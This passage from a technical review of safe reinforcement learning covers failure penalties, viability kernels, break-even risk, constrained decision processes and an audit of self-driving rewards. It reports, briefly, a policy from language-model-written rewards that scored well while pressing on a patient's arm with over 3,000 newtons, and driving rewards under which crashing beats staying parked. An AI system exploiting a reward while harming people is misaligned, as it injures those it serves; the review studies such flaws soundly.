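Some of these costs are part of the task, in which case an alive bonus can offset them, even though the agent also receives it in unviable states. In the continuous formula, a bonus of $b$ per unit of time lowers the threshold by exactly $b\tau$, the failure penalty implicit in the bonus.

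*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) describes a method that in effect applies these rules automatically. A neural network estimates the discounted probability $q$ of a future failure. The method multiplies positive rewards by $1 - \lambda q$ and negative ones by $\lambda q$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, so positive rewards shrink when failure is likely and penalties nearly vanish when it is unlikely. The drawback is that this also changes the task. A car that is barely penalized for braking while it is safe has little reason to brake gently, so the best policy under the new reward may not be the best safe policy under the original one.

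### Finding the kernel from the value function

If the penalty is large enough, the value function also shows where the viability kernel is. In continuous time, the zeroth-order condition says that every state in the kernel has a higher value than every state outside it. For any number $\alpha$ in the gap,

$$\mathcal{X}_V = \{\, x : V_p(x) \geq \alpha \,\}.$$

In discrete time, the same formula holds if the penalty is somewhat larger, to allow for the rewards on the step that leaves the kernel.

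On the shelf with $T_f = 1$ and $p = 10$, values range from $-0.99$ to 0 inside the kernel, and the highest value outside it is $-3.05$. Any threshold $\alpha$ from $-3$ to $-1$ separates the two. A threshold of zero, the obvious choice, would keep only the far end of the shelf. With the satellite's third reward, the gap runs only from $-4.54$ to $-4.53$, and a threshold of zero again selects too small a set. Such a set is conservative, but it may be useless for control because the satellite may be unable to stay inside it.

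The simplest way to find the kernel is to drop the task and keep only the penalty, as in the 1983 pole-balancer. States in the kernel then have a value of 0, and all other states have a negative value, so a perfect critic in that system would have shown from which states the pole can be kept up. Reachability analysis computes the same set, but it requires a value function based on the worst moment of a trajectory. The penalty-only value function is an ordinary sum, which any standard reinforcement learning program can estimate.

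Learned values are only estimates, however, and their errors may be larger than the gap. For the satellite with zero reward and a penalty of 1, the gap is only 0.0054 wide, so an error of 0.01 could put a state on the wrong side. A penalty of 100 makes the gap a hundred times as wide, but it also widens the range of values the program has to learn, and the errors may grow with that range. Penalizing failure earlier or choosing a longer horizon widens the gap relative to the range.

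If the kernel is also closed and bounded, and the value function is smooth inside it with a nonzero slope at the boundary, then $V_p - \alpha$ is a control barrier function. The controller can then use one function both to do the task and to determine which actions a safety filter should allow.

### An independent bound

Thomas and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time by a shorter route, for their penalty of $C$ on every step after a failure. Let $H$ be the largest possible number of steps from an action that leaves the safe region to the failure itself, and let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. The best that can follow such an action is $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. The worst that can follow a safe action is $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action always scores higher if

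$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of 10 steps, $C$ has to exceed about 0.11 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 1.87 at $\gamma = 0.9$. These are equivalent to single penalties of 10.6 and 18.7. The first is close to 10, the total reward the system could collect in ten steps before failing, and the second is larger because the discounting is heavier.

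Under the same worst-case assumptions, the formula of Massiani and colleagues gives 11.6 and 19.7. These differ from the earlier values by exactly 1, which is the last reward that their version allows on the step of failure, so the two results agree.

The two formulas differ in what the designer must know. The bound of Thomas and colleagues requires only the range of the rewards and the horizon, but it assumes that a safe policy may have to accept the lowest reward forever. For the car, that means braking at full force forever, and the bound is about 83 per step, or 8,300 as a single penalty. The formula with $\inf V$ gives 1,910 because it accounts for the car stopping after 25 steps.

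A third threshold covers undiscounted tasks that end at a goal or a failure. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the range of the rewards by the longest time a policy can take if it eventually finishes, then divides by a measure of how much the actions affect the outcome, which is 1 in a deterministic task. The paper describes the result as the smallest penalty that works, but a smaller one can be enough. In the cliff-walking grid where a fall ends the attempt, the longest route that never repeats a square takes 37 moves, so the formula gives a penalty of 37, although any penalty above 13 is enough.

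### Testing the bound on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues use the bound without knowing the dynamics by having the program learn a model. In the theoretical version, the model predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one, and the program values each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action has a value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest value is certain to be safe.

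They tested a practical version on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. An episode ended at a violation, which meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. They removed the alive bonuses that three of these tasks normally include, since those would themselves have penalized failure. The discount factor was 0.99 and the planning horizon was 10 steps, which worked slightly better than 5. The program calculated $C$ from the rewards observed so far, so it needed no tuning. They ran each method five times on each task.

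The program reached returns similar to or higher than those of four other safe learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. Those methods learned without a model, so part of the advantage may come from the model rather than the penalty. A fairer comparison is with the same program at $C = 0$, which learned about as efficiently but violated the safety condition more often. When Thomas and colleagues set $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress on the task. The theorem doesn't rule out slower progress, because it describes the best policy, not how a program learns it.

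The practical version also departs from the theory by averaging several models' predictions instead of using the worst prediction, which had proved too cautious and hampered exploration. The experiments therefore support using the formula to choose a sensible penalty, but they don't test the guarantee.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) repeated the four tasks with three runs of a million steps for each method. The program of Thomas and colleagues again combined high returns with few violations, far ahead of two methods that adjust the weight on safety during training. The paper's own method penalizes the predicted risk of failure on every step, so the penalty applies before a failure occurs. It did better on the hopper and the humanoid and slightly worse on the other two. Because it needs no model of the dynamics, these results suggest that an early penalty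 can partly replace a model's predictions.

Honari and colleagues compared their own method with a standard model-free algorithm whose penalty satisfied the bound. The seven test tasks included walking under a speed limit and turning an egg in a robot hand without crushing it. Their method, which uses the same penalty and also rescales the other rewards, achieved a better overall balance between return and failures during training.

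### The objection from smooth dynamics

The condition on the time to failure is the most restrictive of the four, because many standard models violate it. Engineers often assume that a model is *Lipschitz*, meaning that for some constant $K$, the rates of change at any two states differ by at most $K$ times the distance between them. This excludes sudden changes like the one at the edge of the shelf. Two trajectories under the same actions then separate no faster than $e^{Kt}$.

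Suppose a system at the edge of the kernel can always keep a distance $m$ from failure. A second system that starts a distance $\delta$ outside the kernel and takes the same actions survives for a time of at least $\ln(m/\delta)/K$, which grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks to zero. For example, the satellite's thruster exactly balances gravity at a distance of about 3.1 from the planet, and a satellite hovering very slightly closer falls very slowly at first. The simulation met the condition only because its grid had finitely many states.

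Massiani and colleagues' condition on the time to failure can hold even when the dynamics are Lipschitz, so their claim that it requires non-Lipschitz dynamics is slightly too general. The car moves smoothly, yet it never lasts longer than 2.5 s outside the kernel. At the edge of the kernel it stops exactly at the obstacle, so there is no distance $m$ to spare, and a car that starts any closer hits the obstacle before it has finished braking. Their claim does apply to systems that can hover near a point of no return, such as walkers, unstable aircraft and satellites.

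Whether a finite penalty is enough in such a system depends on the discounting. Take an unstable machine with a limited control, as in Stein's example, and let $y$ be its distance beyond the edge of the kernel. Once $y$ is positive, it grows like $e^t$ even with the control at full force. The machine fails at $y = 1$ and earns a reward of $y$ per unit of time, which is negative inside the kernel. The best safe policy from the edge is to stay there, for a return of 0. The machine can instead step a small distance $\delta$ over the edge and then correct at full force, collecting rewards until it fails at time $\ln(1/\delta)$.

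With $\tau = 0.5$, the excursion scores

$$\delta - (1 + p)\,\delta^2,$$

which is positive whenever $\delta$ is less than $1/(1+p)$. However large the penalty, a small enough excursion pays, so no finite penalty is sufficient. This is the same failure as in the problem of minimizing $x$ subject to $x^2 \leq 0$, where a larger weight only made the violation smaller.

With $\tau = 2$, the same excursion scores $(2 - p)\sqrt{\delta} - 2\delta$, which is negative for every $\delta$ if $p$ is at least 2. In this example, a finite penalty is enough only if the time constant $\tau$ is longer than the time in which deviations grow by a factor of $e$. So a failure penalty can still work with a smooth model, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Massiani and colleagues leave open what the general conditions are for such systems. Those conditions would have to compare slopes as well as values.

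They answer the objection as they do for the pendulum model of walking, by saying that such models are useful for control but wrong about the time to failure. Their other example is landing honeybees, from work that Srinivasan and colleagues published in 2000. A bee slows down as it descends so that its projected time to touchdown stays constant. Its height then shrinks exponentially and in theory never reaches zero. Bees land anyway because they stretch out their legs and touch the surface from a small height.

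The reply shows convincingly that a bound exists. Real machines have play in their joints, noise in their sensors and a limited rate of control, and none can balance within a billionth of a degree of the point of no return. But the size of the threshold depends on how long failure takes, so knowing that the time is finite isn't enough to determine it. Suppose the unstable machine with $\tau = 0.5$ can't make excursions smaller than 0.01. The penalty then has to exceed 99, or 999 if the smallest excursion is 0.001. A more precise machine, or a simulation on a finer grid, needs a larger penalty for the same task. The bee is also a weaker example than the walker, because it shows only that a process can finish sooner than its model predicts, and landing is not a failure the bee is trying to delay.

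Another option is to make the condition true by definition, as the finite-horizon kernel of Eisele and colleagues does, because the horizon bounds the time to failure. However, a state then counts as viable even if the system is certain to fail from it just after the horizon.

For a designer, it is again more useful to penalize failure earlier. If the unstable machine counts as having failed at $y = 0.1$ instead of 1, the threshold for excursions of at least 0.001 drops from 999 to 9.9. Moving the limit inward excludes no safe policy as long as the limit stays outside the kernel, because safe policies never enter the region between 0 and 1.

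## The penalty as a price on risk

When the dynamics are deterministic, a finite penalty can rule out every avoidable failure, because a system that leaves the viability kernel is certain to fail. But an action in a stochastic system may only make failure more likely, and the less likely the failure, the smaller the expected loss from the penalty.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a controller can choose a safe action with return $s$ or a gamble. The gamble returns $g$, which is more than $s$, if it succeeds, and $-p$ if it fails. If it fails with probability $q$, it has the higher expected return when

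$$(1-q)\,g - q\,p > s, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q < \frac{g-s}{g+p}.$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk. With $g = 10$ and $s = 8$, it is 1.8% for a penalty of 100 and 0.2% for a penalty of 1,000. It is above zero for every finite penalty, so a real gain always makes some risk worth taking, and the size of the penalty determines how much. The same was true of the fast and slow trips in the discussion of continuity.

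A penalty works like a price, so the risk it permits depends on what the controller can gain. With a penalty of 100 and a risky action that earns $g = 10$ if it succeeds, the break-even risk is 0.09% if the safe action is worth 9.9, but 9.1% if it is worth nothing. Discounting also raises the break-even risk when failure comes later. If the failure comes 100 steps later and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 100 counts as 37, and the break-even risk for a safe action worth 8 rises from 1.8% to 4.3%.

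The car in the earlier example is moving at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² on a dry road and 6 m/s² on a wet one. It loses a point for every second until it stops, and it can't tell which kind of road it is on. If it starts braking at 6 m/s² when it is 33.3 m from the obstacle, it stops in time on either road. If it waits until 25 m and brakes as hard as it can, it stops 0.42 s sooner on a dry road but crashes on a wet one. When 2% of roads are wet, waiting is optimal unless the collision penalty exceeds about 22. When 0.2% are wet, the penalty has to exceed about 209. The threshold grows without limit as wet roads become rarer, so no single penalty is enough for every level of risk.

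A small change in the penalty can also cause a large change in risk. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives an example with two actions. One costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while the other costs 1 and reaches it half the time. If the penalty for failure is 4, both have an expected cost of 3, and an optimizer may pick either. As the penalty rises past 4, the optimal policy's risk of failure drops from 50% to zero.

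### Finding the price that meets a limit

A designer who would rather set a limit on risk than a price can have the program search for the price. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, did this with a limit $\omega$ on the probability of failure, building on Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* from 2001. For a given weight $\xi$, their program looks for the policy that maximizes

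$$\xi\, V - \rho,$$

where $V$ is the expected return and $\rho$ is now the plain, undiscounted probability of failure. Dividing by $\xi$ gives $V - \rho/\xi$, so if the return is undiscounted too, a weight of $\xi$ is equivalent to a failure penalty of $1/\xi$.

The program starts at $\xi = 0$, where the return doesn't count and the best policy is the one with the lowest risk. If that policy's risk exceeds the limit $\omega$, no policy can meet the limit. Otherwise, the program raises $\xi$ in steps, which gives failure less weight relative to the return, and learns a new policy at each step until the risk exceeds $\omega$.

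Geibel and Wysotzki tested this on a tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. The column works best when the tank's outflow is 0.8, so the cost is the squared deviation from 0.8, summed over 16 time steps. The inflow is random, with an average that falls from 1.8 to 0.2 and then partly recovers. The tank level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Holding the outflow at 0.8 has zero cost, but the level then peaks at 0.74 on average, and with the stated spread of inflows the tank overfills in about three runs out of ten.

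Methods that reduce the *variability* of the return do not help here. The constant outflow always has a cost of zero, so by that measure it carries no risk. Geibel and Wysotzki tried one such method, and adjusting its risk setting did not change how often the tank went outside its limits.

Li and colleagues solved the problem in 2002 with a mathematical program that sets the whole schedule of outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that also sets the schedule in advance and another that reacts to the current level. The table gives the average cost over ten training runs, with 1,000 test runs for each learned controller.

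| Controller | Cost, 20% risk allowed | Cost, 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learned controller that reacts to the level did best, but it had information that a fixed schedule can't use. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. Halving the permitted risk raised the reactive controller's cost by a factor of 2.6. If that controller used all the permitted risk at both limits, the stricter policy is better only when a failure costs more than about 0.12. That threshold is six times the cost of running the tank, though far below the penalties of 100 in common benchmarks.

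In a harder version, the concentrations of the two substances also had to stay within limits. The lowest risk the program could find was 6.2%, so no value of $\xi$ would have let it meet a limit of 5%. The method is a heuristic, and Geibel and Wysotzki restricted it to policies without random choices. The learned risk fluctuated as $\xi$ rose, so picking the highest-return policy within the limit worked better than taking the largest permissible $\xi$.

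### An audit of driving rewards

The risk that a penalty permits can be far from what anyone intended if nobody calculates it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, checked the risk permitted in published work on self-driving cars. They collected every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from respected venues specializing in vehicles, for a total of 19. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Only one of the ten had fully reported its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run.

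They then applied eight "sanity checks", two of which show how a reward treats collisions. One compares a car that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the car that crashed a higher return.

The cause is usually a reward for progress or speed that adds up over the trip. In a 2019 roundabout task by Chen and colleagues, the program earned points equal to its speed in metres per second, ten times a second, and lost 10 points for a collision. At 5 m/s, it earned those 10 points back in a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues put the return at 601.5 for crashing halfway and $-50$ for staying parked until time ran out. The collision penalty would have had to exceed about 660 points for staying parked to score higher than crashing.

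The other check calculates the break-even risk, with staying parked as the safe action. A 2018 task by Isele and colleagues, in which a car has to get across an intersection, shows how this works. The car loses 0.01 points per step of 0.2 s, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 s, and the time limit was 20 s, which gives

- $+0.8$ for a successful crossing (20 steps and the reward of 1);
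- $-1$ for staying put (100 steps);
- $-10.1$ for a crash halfway (10 steps and the penalty of 10).

The break-even risk is therefore

$$\frac{0.8 - (-1)}{0.8 + 10.1} = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 16.5\%.$$

Under this reward, a car that crashes on every seventh crossing scores higher than one that stays where it is. Since the crossing is about 20 m long, this amounts to one collision per 110 m of driving. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, but including the task's discount factor of 0.99 per step lowers the break-even crash risk per crossing only to about 13%.

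They compared such distances with the collision rates of American drivers. None of the nine rewards required driving safer than what they estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest, driving would have scored better than parking even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager, or roughly once per kilometre. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to require the teenager's level of safety.

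The human figures are rough because they count only collisions reported to the police and average over all kinds of road, while intersections are more dangerous per metre than most roads. Also, one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. But these differences are small next to a factor of 2,000.

More importantly, staying parked is rarely the only safe option. If the car at the intersection can cross without risk by waiting 4 s longer, the safe action is worth 0.6, and the break-even risk falls to $0.2/10.9$, or 1.8%. The best policy may therefore be much safer than the audit's figure suggests, but it would still accept one crash in 55 crossings to save 4 s.

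Other flaws were nearly as common. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits, such as staying in the middle of the lane, as well as results. The ten rewards examined in detail all left out something that matters in driving, such as passenger comfort or obeying the law. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the program drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues point out that this tuning fits the reward to one program and one length of training, with unknown effects for others.

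They also consider the argument that penalties should be small because a program that still drives badly may respond to a realistic penalty by learning not to move. They answer that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the program currently drives, so it belongs in the training method and not in the definition of the task. A designer could start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

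### Driving rewards since the audit

Some later reward functions have the same flaw. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated cars 1 point for reaching their goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision, after which they can drive on. Without discounting, a car that crashes once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than if it had never moved. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision. If we count only those two terms and score staying put as 0, driving has the higher expected score until the risk of a collision reaches 67%.

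A large penalty does not guarantee caution. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) describes the collision reward as usually "a large negative number, like -3000". If a successful trip were worth 10 points more than staying put, making the trip would have the higher expected reward as long as the collision risk was below about 0.3%. If it were worth 10,000 points more, that threshold would rise to about 77%. Some designers still set penalties by trial and error. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that the weight on its rewards for ending a run, including the collision penalty, "was empirically tuned".

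In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) come close to directly testing the idea of the penalty as a price. They trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each car its own collision coefficient, drawn at random between 0 and 1, as one of its inputs. The penalty is the coefficient multiplied by $1 + 0.1v$, where $v$ is the speed in m/s. At 10 m/s, a car with a coefficient of 0.1 loses 0.2 points in a collision, less than the 0.25 it earns for reaching one waypoint. Cars with coefficients below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, but would appear in only 19% of random pairs.

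A separate coefficient set the penalty for leaving the road. Cars with a low coefficient left the road more often, but raising it above 0.25 made no further difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a car has little to gain by hitting the edge of the road. In the formula, this means $g - s$ is so small that even a modest penalty makes nearly every such risk not worth taking. The remaining incidents are then mostly errors, which a higher penalty can't prevent directly. The comparison is imperfect because, with coefficients of 0.5 or more, a collision also ended the car's run.

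Better tuning tools help with only part of the problem. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward. Six saw a score for how well their reward agreed with an expert about which of two landings was better. Programs trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five participants. But a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how much risk a reward permits. With $g = 10$ and $s = 8$, penalties of 100 and 1,000 both rank success first, the safe action second and failure last, but the smaller penalty permits about nine times as much risk.

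A policy loses no reward for causing a harm that the reward function leaves out. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote rewards for simulated robots, including one that scratches a patient's itch. One resulting policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

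### Whether a number can stand for a grave harm

Geibel and Wysotzki also had a moral reason for keeping failure out of the return. For a chemical plant that may explode, the return might be the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to measure an explosion in the same units when human lives are at stake.

The usual reply is that anyone who acts under risk puts a number on the harm, whether or not they write it down. Someone who accepts a 1% risk of failure to get 10 points instead of a safe 8 treats the failure as a loss of at most 190, while someone who refuses treats it as a loss of at least 190. Setting a limit on risk also implies such a number. For the feed tank, choosing the 10% limit over the 20% limit added 0.0124 to the cost and avoided one failure in ten runs, which implies a loss of at least 0.12 per failure.

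Governments already set such numbers openly. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every part of a driving reward in money, and point to the *value of a statistical life*, which public agencies use to weigh small risks of death against financial costs. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. At that rate, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. A faster route that saves a passenger $3 worth of time is worth taking only if it adds less than about a 1 in 3.9 million chance of killing someone.

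The reply shows that refusing to name a price doesn't avoid the trade-off, but it doesn't show that a single price explains all of a person's choices. Each choice implies only an upper or lower bound on the price, and the bounds from different choices may contradict each other, as they can for someone who wants to keep the total risk of a trip under a fixed limit. A supporter of pricing would call such choices inconsistent. A critic could answer that the cases differ in ways that a sum of rewards leaves out, such as whether the risk falls on the passenger who saves the time or on a pedestrian.

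Some designers set different penalties for different victims. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and adds 25 for arriving. A reader can object that hitting a pedestrian should count for far more than one and a half times as much as hitting a car, or that neither collision should count for less than an arrival. That objection would be much harder to raise if the trade-off were hidden in the behaviour of a trained network. But an explicit number can still be wrong, and a penalty chosen because training went well with it is not an estimate of harm.

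Making the penalty infinite doesn't solve the problem, because if every available policy has some chance of failure, they all have an expected return of minus infinity. A policy that fails once in a million attempts then ranks no higher than one that fails nine times out of ten. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with an expedition to Mount Everest, where every route carries a risk of death. They contrast it with missing a concert, which costs no more than the ticket.

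For cases like Everest, they propose comparing policies by their probability of reaching the goal and using cost only to break ties. This rule can rank the routes, but it accepts any cost for the slightest improvement in the odds. A climber following it would spend an extra year on the mountain to reduce the risk by one in a billion. If only a crash counts as failure for a car, the best policy is to stay parked, but if failing to arrive also counts, the car has to drive in whatever way makes arrival most likely, however slow.

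## Limits on risk, chance and randomized policies

Geibel and Wysotzki used a heuristic to search for a penalty that would keep a tank controller within a stated risk limit. The theory of constrained decision problems shows that a suitable penalty exists under fairly mild conditions. But a program that optimizes with exactly that penalty can still far exceed the limit, or earn far less return than it could have.

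### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of decisions under chance, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *constrained* Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a limit on an expected cost:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(x_t, u_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(x_t, u_t)\right] \leq \eta.$$

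If $c$ is 1 on the step when the system fails and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits the discounted probability of failure, and $\eta$ is the permitted risk. Setting $\eta = 0$ bans failure.

Designers often want the system to stay safe for a whole run with high probability. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana et al., 2019) calls a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if it keeps the system safe for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. This probability is hard to use in a learning program, which improves its policy by estimating sums over time steps, so the paper instead limits one such sum, the expected number of unsafe steps. If a run of 100 steps has at most 0.05 unsafe steps on average, the chance of at least one unsafe step is at most 5%.

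The substitute guarantees the required safety but can be much stricter than the original limit. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of failing halfway through the run and staying failed for the remaining 50 steps. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, ten times the allowance of 0.05, although its risk is a fifth of the 5% the designer permitted. With discounting and no fixed end, the guarantee covers only a chosen period. For the substitute to guarantee a risk of at most 5% over the first 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted average probability of being safe has to be at least 99.98%.

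### The primal-dual method

To solve such a problem, Paternain and colleagues give the program an extra reward of $\lambda$ for every safe step, where $\lambda$ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The *primal-dual method* alternates between improving the policy (the primal variable) and adjusting the weight (the dual variable):

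$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; \lambda - s\,(U - c_{\min})\right\}.$$

Here $U$ measures how safe the current policy is, $c_{\min}$ is the required level and $s$ is a step size. The weight rises while $U$ is below $c_{\min}$ and falls while $U$ is above it.

Whether any weight reproduces the constrained problem depends on the *duality gap*. Once $\lambda c_{\min}$ is subtracted, the best weighted score is at least the best return within the limit. The weight that minimizes this score gives the tightest upper bound on that return, and the gap is the remaining difference. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin (*Slater's condition*), even though the problem isn't convex in the policy and nonconvex problems often have a gap.

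Randomizing between policies makes the best achievable return a concave function of the permitted risk. Suppose one policy returns 10 with an 8% risk and another returns 4 with a 2% risk. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss at the start gives an average return of 7 with a 5% risk. Changing the odds gives any other mixture, so a graph of the best return against the permitted risk never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Each increase in permitted risk therefore adds at least as much return as a later increase of the same size. This property made a multiplier sufficient in convex optimization.

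A neural network can only approximate an arbitrary policy. If its error is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the resulting loss is at most

$$(B + \lambda)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $\lambda$ is the multiplier of a slightly tighter problem. With $B = 1$, $\lambda = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the loss is at most 1.1, compared with a highest possible return of 100. The result also assumes one fixed set of dynamics. When the designer is unsure of the model, duality is less dependable, and Ma (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, develops a method that doesn't rely on it.

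Paternain and colleagues also prove that the primal-dual method gets close to the best constrained return in a limited number of steps if the learning program nearly solves each weighted problem. This theorem is about the weighted score, and a policy can have the right score without meeting the limit.

### The right penalty with the wrong policy

Massiani and colleagues show this with a two-state system. Their example is easiest to follow as a single choice between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a gamble, which earns 1 point and leads to failure 10% of the time. The designer permits a 1% risk of failure, and the program chooses the gamble with probability $\theta$.

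Its expected return is $\theta$ and its risk is $0.1\,\theta$, so the limit allows $\theta$ to be at most 0.1. The best permitted policy gambles one time in ten, for a return of 0.1. With a failure penalty $p$ instead of the limit, the program maximizes

$$\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p).$$

If $p$ is below 10, the best policy is to always gamble, which takes ten times the permitted risk, and if $p$ is above 10, it is to never gamble, which earns no return. At exactly 10, the bracket is zero and every value of $\theta$ scores the same, so the correct policy only ties with all the others, including the two extremes.

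The duality gap is still zero. Adding back 10 points times the permitted risk of 0.01 raises the best penalized score to 0.1, which is the best return within the limit. The multiplier is therefore correct, but maximizing the penalized score does not single out the right mixture.

A primal-dual program would never settle on one policy for this task if it changed the penalty after each round by the difference between the current risk and the 1% limit. When the penalty is just below 10, the program always gambles, so the risk is 10% and the penalty rises by 0.09. When the penalty is just above 10, it never gambles, so the risk is zero and the penalty falls by 0.01. It therefore gambles in about one round in ten. Its risk averages 1% over many rounds, so a designer could store the policies and pick one at random for each use. But the final policy from training has a risk of either 10% or zero.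 According to Massiani and colleagues, researchers typically just assume that the policies these algorithms find meet the constraint.

Oscillation is also a known problem in practice. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) designed CSPO to correct violations without waiting for the multiplier to adjust. It adds a correction to each policy update based on the shortest distance to the safety boundary. In navigation and walking tests, it returned to safety faster than other primal-dual and penalty methods and achieved higher reward within the constraints.

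### When the tie matters

A tie arises only if the limit falls between the risks of two policies that don't randomize. Suppose half of a car's trips start at junction A, where a gamble worth 1 point fails 10% of the time, and half start at junction B, where a gamble worth the same fails 2% of the time. If at most 1% of all trips may fail, the best policy always gambles at B and never at A. With any failure penalty between 10 and 50 points, this is also the only optimal policy, so there is no tie.

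Now suppose only one trip in ten starts at B. Gambling there uses 0.2 percentage points of the permitted risk, and the best policy uses the remaining 0.8 by gambling on about 9% of the trips from A. The best behaviour at A has therefore changed, even though the junction is the same. With a fixed penalty, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how often trips start elsewhere, so the designer would have to recalculate the penalty, and even then gambling and not gambling at A would tie.

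Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks with a permitted risk above zero. That is right if the designer needs the exact optimum, but a designer who can accept a slightly lower return can set the penalty just above the critical value and stay below the limit. At the junctions, this cuts the average return from 0.18 to 0.10, which is a large loss. The loss would usually be much smaller in a task with many decisions that each carry a small part of the risk. It is also debatable whether people want the exact optimum, since a car that takes the risky option on 9% of its trips from A exposes those passengers to a 10% risk and the others to none.

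Jiang, Mai and colleagues avoid the multiplier by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalizing only the trajectories that break the limit. For example, a delivery robot might be allowed ten seconds per trip in a restricted area. If its state includes the time already used, the robot can anticipate that an eleventh second there would be a failure, and penalties work well for keeping it out of such states. The method helps less when the cost is a single crash, because there is no partly used allowance to track.

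### Why a ban on failure has no such problem

If the permitted risk in the single choice is zero, the only permitted policy is never to gamble. Any penalty above 10 makes that policy the only optimal one, so the designer doesn't need to set the penalty to an exact value or break a tie.

More generally, an average of probabilities can be zero only if every one of them is zero. A limit of zero therefore applies to each trajectory separately, and permits only the actions in each state that keep the system in the viability kernel. Massiani and colleagues point out that this leaves an *unconstrained* decision problem inside the kernel. Such problems always have an optimal policy that doesn't randomize or depend on where the system is likely to start. With a positive limit, a risk taken in one state uses up some of the allowance for the others, so the states can't be treated separately.

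The result of Paternain and colleagues doesn't cover a risk limit of zero. It relies on Slater's condition, which here requires a policy whose risk is strictly below the limit, and no policy has a risk below zero. The proof that a finite penalty is enough needed the bound on the time to failure instead.

A finite penalty can still ensure safety when the dynamics are random, as long as a risk-free alternative exists and the risk of the other actions isn't arbitrarily small. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to noisy systems if a robust version of the viability kernel exists. If that kernel is empty, so that no policy is safe against every disturbance, they expect penalties to harm optimality.

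### The Minmax penalty

To handle tasks where no policy is free of risk, Nangue Tasse and colleagues redefine a safe policy as one that makes the probability of failure as low as possible from every state, even if that probability is 25%. They ask how large the penalty must be, in their undiscounted tasks, for every optimal policy to be safe in this sense.

Their answer, the *Minmax penalty*, depends on two properties of the task. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish from any state, leaving out policies that may never finish. The *controllability* $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely:

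$$C = \min_{\pi_1 \neq \pi_2}\, \max_x\, \left|\, \Pr(\text{safe end} \mid x, \pi_1) - \Pr(\text{safe end} \mid x, \pi_2) \,\right|.$$

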